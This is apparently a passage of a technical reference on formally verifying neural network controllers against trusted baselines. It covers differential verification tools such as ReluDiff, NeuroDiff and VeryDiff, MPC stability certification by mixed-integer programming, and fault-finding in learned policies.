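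A proof about single decisions is more useful when the baseline has itself been proved safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a control envelope as the baseline, which is a rule that gives a set of safe actions for each state. For a car approaching an obstacle, the rule might allow an action only if the car could still stop in time afterwards. Every allowed action leads to a state in which at least one action, braking, is still allowed, so a car that always obeys the rule will never hit the obstacle, however long it drives. It is therefore enough to prove that each of the network's decisions obeys the rule. The ACAS Xu table does not give this kind of guarantee, because it minimises expected cost and accepts a small risk of collision.

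### Comparing two networks directly

The box method needs a table whose entries define the permitted actions. But the baseline is often another network, for example when engineers shrink a tested network by rounding its weights or removing some connections. A tool then has to compare the two networks without such a table.

The obvious method is to calculate the range of each network's output and subtract one range from the other, but this gives very loose bounds on the difference even for networks with a single neuron. For example, suppose the original is ReLU(x) and the smaller copy is ReLU(0.9x), with x between 0 and 1. The original's output lies between 0 and 1, and the copy's between 0 and 0.9. Subtracting these ranges puts the difference, copy minus original, anywhere from −1 to 0.9. The true difference is 0.9x − x = −0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0. The subtraction ignores that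 both networks receive the same x, so it includes the impossible case in which the copy receives 0 while the original receives 1.

Cutting the input range into smaller pieces helps, but slowly. Proving that the difference never exceeds 0.11 in this example would take 90 pieces. If a network had five inputs and each needed such fine cuts, it would take nearly six billion. Better tools keep the formulas x and 0.9x for as long as possible, so that the shared input cancels out. But when a neuron may be either on or off in the region, these tools have to approximate, and they lose much of the connection between the two networks.

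Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, track the difference itself. Their tool, also called ReluDiff, pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and goes through both networks together, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron has the value v in the original and v′ in the copy, and that it feeds the next layer through a connection with weight w in the original and w′ in the copy. The difference it passes on is

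w′v′ − wv = w′(v′ − v) + (w′ − w)v

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, scaled by the weight. The second is the difference added by the change in the weight. In the example above, both networks receive the same input, so the first term is zero. The second is −0.1 times a number between 0 and 1, which gives the correct range of −0.1 to 0. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so a small difference stays small even if the tool can't determine whether the neurons are on or off.

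When a network is compared with an identical copy of itself, both terms are zero in every layer, and ReluDiff finishes the proof in less than a second. ReluVal and DeepPoly were designed for single networks. ReluVal ran for several hours on this comparison without an answer, and DeepPoly could not have found a proof however long it ran.

When the range is still too wide, ReluDiff tries some sample inputs to see if any breaks the limit. If none does, it cuts the input region in two and repeats the analysis on each half. It cuts along the input variable that seems to affect the difference most, which may not be the one that affects the outputs most.

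Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks, including the 45 for ACAS Xu, and on copies whose weights they had shortened from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 problems, while neither of the other tools proved more than 413. In one set of problems, ReluDiff checked 42 ACAS Xu networks in 48.6 seconds (the paper also gives 46.8). ReluVal took more than six hours and left eight of them unproved. It cut the inputs into more than 66 million pieces, compared with about 66,000 for ReluDiff.

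These conditions were favourable because shortening a weight to 16 bits usually changes it by less than 0.1%. If engineers had trained the two networks separately, the tenth neuron in one would have no particular relation to the tenth neuron in the other. The second term would then be large at every layer, and tracking the difference would help much less.

### Tighter bounds with NeuroDiff

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) computes tighter bounds than ReluDiff. When ReluDiff can't determine whether a neuron is on or off, it often replaces the difference with a fixed minimum and maximum, which discards how the difference depended on the inputs. NeuroDiff uses linear formulas as bounds instead, which preserves part of this dependence.

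NeuroDiff also assigns variables to some of the differences inside the network, so that they can cancel out later. Suppose a difference d lies between −1 and 1, and a later layer computes 3d − d. Treating the two terms as unrelated gives a range of −4 to 4, while tracking d as a single variable gives 2d, which lies between −2 and 2. Assigning a variable to every difference would take too much computation and could make the result worse, so NeuroDiff favours the early layers, where an error has the most layers left to grow through.

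The table shows how much each step helps when comparing a small two-input network with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Range for the difference in output |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff with sloping limits only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff with sloping limits and a named difference | −1.65 to 1.18 |

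The two improvements work best together. In the test with the largest image changes on a large network that recognises handwritten digits, sloping limits alone made the bounds 1.59 times tighter, and named differences alone made them only 1.01 times tighter. Using both made the bounds 2.93 times tighter.

For ACAS Xu, Paulsen and colleagues had allowed each cost to differ by up to 0.05 in either direction, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Paulsen and Wang point out that this band spans a tenth of the scale, and they repeated the test with a limit of 0.01. NeuroDiff left five problems unproved, while an improved version of ReluDiff left 52.

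Even the stricter limit does not guarantee the same action. Suppose the original network gives "weak left" a cost of 0.100 and "weak right" a cost of 0.105, while the copy gives them 0.108 and 0.099. Neither cost has changed by more than 0.01, but the original chooses weak left and the copy chooses weak right.

### Three definitions of equivalence

The value of an equivalence proof therefore depends on how equivalence is defined. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) compares three definitions. Let f be the original network, g the new one, and X the region of inputs to check.

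- **Equivalence within ε:** for every input in X, the outputs of f and g differ by less than ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every input in X, f and g have the same top choice.
- **δ-Top-1 equivalence:** for every input in X where f has a confidence of at least δ in its top choice, g has the same top choice.

The first suits a policy that outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle, and control engineers can use a similar limit to study whether a system stays stable. The first also partly solves the averaging problem in ACAS Xu. If every cost is within ε of the original, every average is too, so the chosen action can change only where the original's two best averages are less than 2ε apart.

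Top-1 equivalence is the natural definition for a policy that picks from a list. It neither implies equivalence within ε nor follows from it. For example, if g doubled every output of f, the two would always have the same top choice, but their outputs could be far apart.

Top-1 equivalence and equivalence within ε are both hard to prove. Earlier work showed that proving equivalence within ε is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues show the same for Top-1 equivalence. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. The tools can still handle many practical cases because these are often much easier than the worst case.

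Tracking differences did not help prove Top-1 equivalence, and even slowed the proofs down. To see why, suppose a tool proves that the top choice's lead over any rival, measured by score, is at most 0.5 smaller in g than in f. Then f and g must make the same choice wherever f's lead is more than 0.5. But Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where f's lead is 0.01, and there the limit doesn't rule out a different choice by g.

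The third definition leaves these close calls out. Many networks convert their scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which gives option i a confidence of

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

If policy f assigns its top action a confidence of at least δ, every other action has a confidence of at most 1 − δ. The ratio between two confidences is e raised to the difference between their scores, so the top action's score leads every other score by at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, this lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. Proving that every lead shrinks by less than ln 9 from f to g is then enough to show that g chooses the same action.

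Teuber and colleagues built these ideas into a tool called VeryDiff. It describes the possible values of each neuron as a central value plus multiples of several unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The two networks and their difference share unknowns, so more of the error cancels out. They tested the tool on networks that had neurons or connections removed and, in some cases, were then trained further. The table gives the number of problems for which each tool proved equivalence.

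| Definition | Networks | VeryDiff | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ε | aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 |
| Within ε | handwritten digits | 352 | 175 |
| δ-Top-1 | particle physics | 77 | 18 |

In all three rows, the best other tool was α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On the particle physics problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster. The networks in these problems have a practical reason to be made smaller, because they must classify collision debris at CERN's Large Hadron Collider in real time.

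VeryDiff is less effective at showing that two networks differ. On the handwritten digits, it found 62 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 110. VeryDiff also can't guarantee an answer for every problem, and its advantage may shrink as the weights of the two networks move further apart.

The confidence level also limits how useful some of the proofs are. For three of the particle physics networks, VeryDiff could prove equivalence only where the original network was at least 99.99999% confident, which may be a very small part of the inputs. The definition also relies on the original network's confidence, which Teuber and colleagues consider acceptable because engineers already trust that network. But for collision avoidance, the excluded inputs could be the most important. The ACAS Xu costs are closest together at very short range, so a network trained on them would probably have little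 confidence in its choice there.

### Proofs for most inputs

Another way to weaken the requirement is to allow a small share of exceptions. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, point out that a strict proof can fail both for a compressed network that differs too much from the original on 0.5% of inputs and for one that does so on 10%. SimCert aims to prove that the two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a given share of inputs. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff need two networks with the same layout, but SimCert can also handle a network with neurons removed, by putting dummy neurons that output zero in their place.

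SimCert calculates two linear formulas that enclose the difference between the networks, then uses an inequality from probability theory to estimate how often the formulas' values stay within the limit. Earlier methods used Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only how widely a quantity can range. In SimCert, Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which also considers how much the quantity usually varies. This suits compressed networks because their difference from the original is small for most inputs.

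In one example, a single input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the difference between the policies' actions lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the limit on that difference is 0.5 in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs are within the limit, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 23.6%. With only one input, the two formulas can also be checked directly. The upper one never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56, so at least 78% of inputs are within the limit. Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's here, but its guarantee can still fall far short of what the same formulas support.

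SimCert's basic definition measures a share of the input space by volume, which gives rare and common situations the same weight, so the result is also not a probability of failure. If two drone policies agreed on 99% of that space, the remaining 1% could contain most of the close encounters.

Other researchers have used the same techniques to compare two runs of one network, which shows whether a small change in the input, such as a sensor error, can cause a large change in the output. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts VeryDiff's method to this problem. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves how a tool splits a difficult problem into cases. Most tools split by whether a neuron is on or off, but the paper's tool, SABRE, splits by which run gives the neuron a higher value.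 On a set of 817 problems, including some with ACAS Xu networks, this solved more than splitting on individual neurons did, although SABRE still can't settle every case. The same kind of split might also help with two different networks, since ReluDiff and its successors also track how a neuron's value differs between the two.

All these tools work on small networks. The largest in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff tests had 4,096 neurons between its inputs and outputs, far fewer than a modern language model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a way to prove equivalence for large models, but it checks whether two pieces of software, written for different frameworks, implement the same model. Both versions are supposed to carry out the same calculation, so a tool can look for rules that turn one into the other, but no such rules exist for two models with different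 training.

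## How far can a learned controller depart from its baseline and stay stable?

ACAS Xu chooses from five advisories, so a network can match its table exactly. But a controller that sets a continuous quantity, such as a motor's voltage, almost never matches its baseline exactly, so engineers need to know how large the difference can get before the system becomes unstable. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) studies this for neural networks that imitate a slower controller already known to be stable. It uses existing proofs about the slower controller to prove properties of the network.

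### Model predictive control and stability

The slow controller uses model predictive control. It looks for the plan that minimises the total of distance from a target and control effort over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The plan must stay within limits such as a maximum voltage. The controller carries out only the first action of the plan, then measures the state again and makes a new plan.

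This works well in a refinery, where there is plenty of time between decisions, but power electronics may allow only microseconds. For simple systems, engineers can compute the answers in advance and store them, but the storage can grow exponentially with the number of limits. Schwan and colleagues cite a comparison on a system with only two state variables. The stored answers took up 518 kB and each decision took 12.9 milliseconds, while a network needed 17 kB and 1.5 milliseconds.

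The original controller's proof of stability does not apply to the network. Here, a controlled system is stable if, when it starts close to the target, it stays close and gets ever closer over time. Stability is a property of the closed loop, meaning the controller and the system it controls together.

The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step until the system reaches the target. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves like this. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) shows why the number must be lowest at the target, using a system whose distance from the target, x = 0, doubles at every step. The function (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 falls at each step near the target,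 but only because it has a peak there and the system moves away from it.

How far a learned controller can safely depart from its baseline can depend on the state and on the direction of the departure. In a simple invented example, x is the signed distance from the target, and the baseline halves it at every step. The learned controller's action differs from the baseline's by e, so the next distance is 0.5x + e. If x² is the Lyapunov function, then for positive x it falls as long as e is between −1.5x and 0.5x. That range is −15 to 5 at x = 10, but only −0.15 to 0.05 at x = 0.1. If e is always 0.05, the system settles at a distance of 0.1 instead of reaching the target.

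### Finding the largest difference

Schwan and colleagues begin by finding the state where the two controllers' actions differ most. They describe both controllers with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables, so the search becomes a mixed-integer program, a standard type of problem for commercial solvers.

Take a single ReLU neuron with an input z between −2 and 3 and an output u = max(0, z). With a yes-or-no variable β, which is either 0 or 1, four constraints describe it exactly:

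- u ≥ 0
- u ≥ z
- u ≤ z + 2(1 − β)
- u ≤ 3β

If β = 1, the third constraint becomes u ≤ z. Together with the second, it forces u = z, so the neuron is on. If β = 0, the fourth becomes u ≤ 0. Together with the first, it forces u = 0, so the neuron is off. The constraints rule out the wrong β. For example, if z = −1, setting β to 1 would force u = −1, which violates the first constraint. Writing these constraints for every neuron describes the whole network.

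The baseline is harder to describe because its action is the solution to an optimisation problem, but we can recognise the best plan without solving that problem. Each limit has a multiplier, which measures how much the objective would fall if the limit were slightly looser. In the best plan, every limit is either reached or has a multiplier of zero, and one yes-or-no variable per limit records which. The other conditions are linear. For a linear system with a quadratic objective, a plan that meets all these conditions is the best one.

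The solver then treats the state as an unknown and maximises the difference between the two actions. It first lets every yes-or-no variable take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the difference. Next it fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, which gives a tighter limit for each case, and continues with the other variables. It drops a case when that case's limit is no higher than a difference already found at a real state. This gives the exact largest difference and the state where it occurs. Verifiers for pairs of networks, such as ReluDiff, also bound a difference, but they require both policies to be networks.

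### Using a baseline that tolerates errors

The first way to turn this number into a guarantee is to choose a baseline that remains stable when something disturbs its actions. Tube model predictive control, for example, plans within tightened limits so the real path has room to stray, and adds a simple correction that pulls the system back toward the plan.

Suppose engineers have proved that the baseline stays stable under any disturbance to its action of up to 0.1. If the network's action never differs from the baseline's by more than 0.1, running the network is the same as running the baseline with a disturbance it can tolerate. The proof covers every possible sequence of such disturbances, so it also covers the network, even if its action always differs from the baseline's in the same direction.

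This proof shows only that the system reaches a small region around the target, such as within 0.1 of it in the invented example. To reach the target itself, Schwan and colleagues switch to a simple linear controller once the system is inside that region. This controller is stable and keeps the system there.

This tolerance requires tighter limits, which leave fewer states from which the baseline can find a plan. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) tests a drone that moves up and down. The paper's robust design is simpler and has no correction to pull the drone back. Tolerating a thrust error of 3 newtons, when thrust can range from −30 to 30 newtons, cut the permitted range of altitudes by 31% and of speeds by 37% by the end of a 30-step plan.

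### Checking that the cost still falls

The second way works with an ordinary baseline and checks stability directly. In a well-designed model predictive controller, the objective value of the best plan is a Lyapunov function. Schwan and colleagues check whether this value still falls when the network chooses the actions.

Suppose the best plan from the current state costs 100. The best plan that begins with the network's action costs 103, of which 8 is the cost of the first step. Once the system has taken that step, the rest of the plan costs 95, so the best plan from the new state costs at most 95. The network's action made the plan 3 more expensive, but the step used up 8, so the cost still fell by at least 5. In general, let J* be the cost of the best plan, J the cost of the best plan that begins with the network's action, and ℓ the cost of the first step. The condition is

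J − J* ≤ ℓ − ε‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target and ε is a small positive number. The last term ensures that the cost falls by a definite amount whenever the system is away from the target.

The argument relies on some further conditions:

- From every state under consideration, at least one plan that begins with the network's action must stay within the limits. Otherwise the network could steer the system into a state from which the baseline has no plan at all.
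- Close to the target, a simple linear controller must be able to take over, and each of its steps must reduce the remaining cost by at least the cost of that step. The rest of the old plan is one step too short to serve as a new plan, and this condition allows the controller to add the missing step at no extra cost.
- The network's action must vary continuously with the state and, at the target, must be the action that holds the system there. If it isn't, the system leaves the target as soon as it arrives.

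Even then, the system could leave the region that the solver checked while the cost is still falling. The guarantee therefore covers a smaller region, the states whose cost is below some level, which is set low enough that all of these states lie inside the checked region. Because the cost only falls, the system can't leave this smaller region.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the best plan from the new state may have a lower cost than the rest of the old plan. Schwan and colleagues also have a version that computes and compares the lowest possible costs before and after the step. Both versions are a harder type of problem than finding the largest difference, because they subtract one cost from another and the costs contain squared terms.

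### The power converter

Schwan and colleagues tested the method on a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one direct-current voltage into another by rapidly switching on and off. Its state is a current and an output voltage. Its only input is the duty cycle, the share of time the switch is on, which ranges from 0 to 1. The baseline plans ten steps ahead and aims for 5 volts and 0.05 amps, within limits of 0 to 7 volts and 0 to 0.2 amps. The researchers trained a small network on the baseline's outputs in 5,000 states.

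The largest difference in the duty cycle was 0.24, almost a quarter of the full range, at zero current and 6.79 volts. Both versions of the cost check still proved the system stable.

The equations of the converter show how such a large difference can be harmless. If i is the current, v the voltage and u the duty cycle, then one step later

next current = 0.971i − 0.010v + 0.149u

next voltage = 1.732i + 0.970v + 0.181u

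At zero current and 6.79 volts, the duty cycle must be at least 0.46 to keep the current from going negative. Suppose the baseline sets it to 0.46 and the network sets it to 0.70. The voltage is so far above the 5-volt target that it falls in both cases, to 6.67 volts with the baseline and 6.71 volts with the network. The network can set a new duty cycle a ten-thousandth of a second later.

The direction of the error also matters. If the network set the duty cycle to 0.22, the current would fall below zero, breaking a limit and putting the state outside the region that the guarantee covers. The proof of stability therefore does not mean that the network can handle every state that the baseline can. The network works in a smaller region, whose exact shape is unknown.

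Schwan and colleagues calculate an outer estimate, which contains the whole stable region, and an inner estimate, in which stability is certain. The inner estimate is very small because they assume that the network's action changes with the state as fast as it can and in the worst direction. In practice, the action usually changes more slowly.

A second network, with two layers of 50 neurons, was trained to imitate a robust baseline that tolerates differences of up to 0.1. This baseline plans 20 steps ahead, which enlarges the set of states from which it can find a plan. The largest difference between the network and the baseline was 0.073, which is within that tolerance.

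| | Ordinary baseline | Robust baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in duty cycle | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| What the solver proves | the cost falls at every step | the difference stays below 0.1 |
| Where the guarantee holds | somewhere between the inner and outer estimates | wherever the baseline can find a plan |
| Where the system ends up | at the target | in a small region around the target |

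The robust version makes it much clearer where the guarantee holds, but it requires closer imitation of the baseline. A tolerance of 0.1 would have ruled out the first network, which is stable despite a difference of 0.24.

The first network also ran on a real converter with a cheap microcontroller. Each decision took 22 to 27.5 of the 100 microseconds available, and the converter settled in 2.33 milliseconds without breaking a limit. This is encouraging because the proof applies only to a linear approximation of the real circuit.

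### Comparison with a single tolerance

Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, had already calculated how much a learned controller's actions can differ from those of an ordinary baseline, treating the difference as a disturbance. If the difference is small enough, the system gets close to the target. Proving that it reaches the target requires a second limit, on how quickly the difference changes as the state changes.

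Schwan and colleagues compared the two methods on a standard problem in which the controller sets an object's acceleration to bring it to rest at a given point. Proving that the object got close to the target required the network's actions to differ from the baseline's by at most 0.1673, and sufficiently large networks met this limit. Proving that it reached the target required a difference of at most 0.0010, which no network achieved. The difference also changed with the state much faster than this proof allowed, often by orders of magnitude. The cost check proved that the object reached the target even with some very small networks that had failed the 0.1673 limit. It failed for networks with a single layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which they attributed to chance in training.

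Fabiani and Goulart accept that a network can fail their test and still work well. A difference just above their tolerance can prevent the system from settling if it occurs in the worst state and the worst direction, so no higher tolerance would be safe for every network. But a particular network may make its largest errors where they do little damage, as the converter's probably did. The cost check can account for this because it is applied to each state separately.

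### Computing times

The solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because each neuron adds a binary variable. A longer horizon also slows the solver, because each extra step adds constraints. The number of state variables has no such direct effect. Finding the largest difference was faster than checking the cost on small problems but slower on larger ones, even though checking the cost is harder in theory.

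Sosnin and Tsay (2024) show in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* that this is already a problem for networks of 60 neurons. They looked for the largest difference in a linear system with four state variables and two inputs, using 100 networks with six layers of ten neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60. Within an hour per network, on a server using up to 32 threads, the solver finished at most 73 of the six-layer networks and at most 25 of the single-layer ones.

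These results come from the best method for calculating the range of each neuron's input, such as −2 to 3 in the example above. With the simplest method, the solver solved 67 and 19 problems. Tighter ranges help because they put tighter limits on the difference, so the solver can drop cases sooner. But the improvement was modest, and Sosnin and Tsay conclude that most of the difficulty comes from describing the baseline.

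Schwan and colleagues consider such times manageable because the proof needs doing only once, before anyone uses the controller. They also point out that testing on random samples can be slow. One such study needed about 500 hours to show that a learned controller was stable with a probability of 99%.

### Nonlinear systems

The method requires linear dynamics, but many real systems are nonlinear. Alsmeier and colleagues extend the first approach, which uses a robust baseline, to nonlinear systems. They place training examples so close together that the learned controller's difference from the baseline cannot grow much between them, rather than using a solver to find the largest difference.

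The main example is a chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. The baseline tolerates a difference of up to 0.05 in its action. At the training examples, the network's action may differ from the baseline's by at most 0.01, which leaves 0.04 for any additional difference at the states in between. Per unit of distance between states, the baseline's action changes by at most about 3.15 and the network's by at most 3.5. Every state must therefore be within 0.04 / (3.15 + 3.5) ≈ 0.006 of an example, which required 6.4 million examples. The finished network was about 35 times faster than the baseline, and in 16,000 decisions its action never differed from the baseline's by more than 0.0009.

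The guarantee may not hold, because Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the figure of 3.15 from 10,000 sample points and the true maximum could be higher. The guarantee also requires the nearest example to lie in the same smooth part of the baseline's policy as the state, which close spacing does not ensure. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With four variables, halving the spacing takes about 16 times as many examples.

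*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) extends the cost check by allowing the network's plan to cost up to η‖x‖² + β more than the best plan, where η and β are constants. If β is zero, this allowance shrinks to zero at the target, and the system reaches the target. Otherwise, the system ends up in a region around the target whose size depends on β.

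Wang and colleagues tested this on two connected water tanks, with a network that produces a whole ten-step plan. Only 39% of its plans stayed within the limits, but a quick correction raised this to 99.9%. The corrected network was still about 105 times faster than the baseline. They estimated the cost of the network's plans from samples, so the resulting bound holds, with 99% confidence, for at least 95% of the states in each part of the region. The system may pass through the remaining states, so they acknowledge that the bound alone does not prove stability.

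Nonlinear systems also make the baseline less trustworthy. Many stability proofs assume that the solver finds the best plan, but it may stop at one that is only better than similar plans. Sambharya, Anand and Pappas (2026) analyze such controllers without this assumption in *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers*. They search for the starting state from which the controller does worst, and can calculate exactly how much worse its plan is than the best one. Their method could be used to check a baseline before training a network to copy it.

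### Proofs without a baseline

The baseline's cost is a convenient Lyapunov function because it already exists, but another function may suit the network better. Detailleur and colleagues search for a new one, using an exact description of the network and allowing some nonlinear dynamics. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) adds a way to enlarge the region of proven stability step by step, which helps when the inner estimate of the stable region is very small.

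Engineers can also train the controller to be easier to verify. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports stable regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of the methods it was compared with. Its proofs use α,β-CROWN, which was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, previously the most common tool. However, the largest systems the method could verify had six state variables.

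## Which disagreements deserve attention?

Two policies can disagree often without either being unsafe. The network that controlled the power converter stayed stable although its duty cycle differed from the baseline's by up to 0.24. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of driving policies on the same reward function for the same number of steps, until both could merge into another lane almost perfectly. Over 1,000 merges, the two policies in a pair still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. A tester can't review that many cases after every update, so they need a way to find the few that matter.

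### Bugs and faults

A disagreement matters for safety if it leads to an avoidable failure. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, use this idea to trace a failure back to the decision that caused it. They assume that an action can have several possible outcomes, and they attach no probabilities to them. Their definitions are as follows, with "safe" and "unsafe" in the simpler form given by Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*:

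- A state is safe if at least one policy is certain to avoid failure from there, however its actions turn out. Otherwise the state is unsafe.
- A bug is a safe state from which the learned policy can end in failure.
- A fault is a decision that the learned policy makes in a safe state and that can lead to an unsafe one.

Let V^π(s) be 1 if policy π can end in failure from state s and 0 if it can't, and let V*(s) be the lowest value any policy achieves. Then s is a bug if V^π(s) = 1 and V*(s) = 0. This definition adapts one from *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022), which looks for states from which a policy misses its goal or reaches it at too high a cost.

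A state can be a bug even if the policy acted correctly there, so finding a bug does not locate the policy's mistake. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, although the turn was fine. For the car from the beginning of this reference, travelling at 25 m/s, the two policies disagree while the gap is between 78 m and 30 m, but the crash is avoidable only until 39 m. Every state between 78 m and 39 m is therefore a bug, but the fault is the decision not to brake at 39 m. Over the last 9 m, the policies still disagree, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

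A small invented example with uncertain outcomes will help compare methods. A delivery robot starts at a fork, where it can take the left or the right corridor. Both lead to the top of a ramp. If it rolls down slowly, it always reaches the loading dock. If it rolls down fast, it reaches the dock 90% of the time and skids 10% of the time. In a skid, it can brake, which ends in a crash 80% of the time, or steer, which ends in a crash 30% of the time. If it doesn't crash, it still reaches the dock.

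| Place | Learned policy | Baseline | State | Bug? | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | left | right | safe | yes | no |
| Ramp | fast | slow | safe | yes | yes |
| Skid | brake | steer | unsafe | no | no |

The policies disagree in all three places. The disagreement at the fork is harmless because the robot can still roll down slowly afterwards. Rolling down fast is the fault. In the skid, steering is clearly better than braking, but the skid is not a bug under these definitions because no policy can rule out a crash from there.

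The last row shows a weakness of ignoring probabilities. If the robot skidded only once in a million runs, rolling down fast would still count as a fault. If every action carried some tiny risk of failure, as in real traffic, every state would count as unsafe and the learned policy would have no bugs. The definitions work best where a good policy can rule out failure.

### Repairs that change only a few decisions

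Once a tester has found a bug, it helps to know how much of the policy has to change. Jain and colleagues measure how far an alternative policy π′ departs from the learned policy π, starting from state s:

δ(π, π′) = the largest number of steps, in any run of π′ from s, at which π′ and π choose different actions

A state is r-safe if some alternative with δ ≤ r is certain to avoid failure from there. An r-safe state is an r-bug if the learned policy can fail from there. In the robot example, the fork is a 1-bug because changing "fast" to "slow" at the ramp is enough to avoid failure. Changing "left" to "right" at the fork would not help, since the robot would reach the same ramp and still roll down fast. If the learned policy also tended to speed up again halfway down, the repair would need two changes.

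If changing one decision is enough to fix a bug, the learned policy can handle everything that follows, so the problem is local. Knowing only that a bug exists is less informative, because it means that some policy survives, but that policy might have almost nothing in common with the learned one. Jain and colleagues suggest that the number of changes needed could help experts judge how serious a bug is.

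The number counts changes per run, so when actions have several outcomes, a "one-decision" repair may change one decision in some runs and a different one in others. Jain and colleagues tried counting changes across the whole policy, but this took far too much computation. The per-run count also includes every repetition of a change, so if the only safe option is to wait forever in a place where the learned policy would move on, the state is a bug but not an r-bug for any finite r.

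### Finding the fault

Jain and colleagues find faults in three stages, starting with fuzzing, which looks for runs that end in failure. The policy fixes the actions, so the fuzzer can only choose among their possible outcomes. It estimates how close each resulting state is to failure. For example, a truck that must not drive past position 100 is closer to failure at 95 than at 80. The fuzzer looks ahead until one state is closer to failure than the others, continues from there, and repeats until the run fails or can no longer fail.

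The second stage is the test oracle, which takes states from the failed run and checks whether a safe policy exists from each. The most successful algorithm, TarjanSafe, tries an action and checks every possible outcome. If any outcome is unsafe, it goes back and tries another action. If the outcomes lead back to states it is already checking, the robot or truck could loop without failing, which also counts as safe. The search has to find a policy that stays safe whatever the outcome, whereas a reference trace needs only one successful run.

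The third stage applies the same check backwards along the failed run, storing the results to avoid repeating work. A fault is a point where the states change from safe to unsafe. A run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure must contain at least one fault. It can contain several, because the system may recover from a bad decision by luck and then make another.

The benchmarks included block stacking, sliding puzzles, four control problems such as balancing a pole, and a truck that must deliver packages along a line without driving past either end. In some versions, the truck's attempts to brake can fail. The policies were neural networks, and for the new problems Jain and colleagues picked the best-performing network that was still unsafe. They ran each version of the fuzzer 1,000 times per problem. Aiming for states close to failure found many more failed runs than choosing outcomes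 at random. The exceptions were the control problems, where each action has only one outcome, and block stacking, where no version found a failure. Looking ahead without a limit found the most failures but was the slowest.

The oracle gave an answer for almost every state in a fraction of a second. Its search is much easier than finding the best policy, because the alternative policy only has to avoid failure. A search restricted to one or two changed decisions was no faster at confirming bugs, and it missed many of them because it could not use a loop that contained a changed decision. However, it was often faster at showing that no repair of the allowed size existed.

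TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and nearly always exactly one, so a reviewer can usually trace a long failed run to a single decision. The other 14% are not necessarily misses, since a run that starts in an unsafe state may contain no fault.

Schmalz and Jain later showed that TarjanSafe can be extremely slow on some problems. In one family of examples, a problem with 102 states makes it follow 2⁵⁰ different paths. Their new algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and changes it only where it finds unsafe states, which keeps the work manageable even in the worst case. iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe on larger versions of the earlier benchmarks. On a version of the game Flappy Bird, its advantage in confirming safe states grew exponentially with problem size.

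A verdict of "avoidable" can mean less than it sounds, because the safe alternative doesn't have to do the task. For example, a truck can avoid driving past the end of the line by never moving. A trusted baseline completing the delivery from the same state without failing is stronger evidence against the learned policy than a loop found by the search.

### Ranking states by importance

When failure can't be completely avoided, the tester has to consider probabilities. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) does this with importance-driven testing, which concentrates on the states where the choice of action most affects safety. The method needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome.

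At first, the method knows nothing about the learned policy's decisions. For every state, it calculates two probabilities of staying safe. The optimistic estimate assumes the safest possible action wherever the policy's decision is still unknown, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the most dangerous one. The true probability for the learned policy must lie between them. The importance of a state s is

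rank(s) = max over actions a, a′ of [e(s, a) − e(s, a′)]

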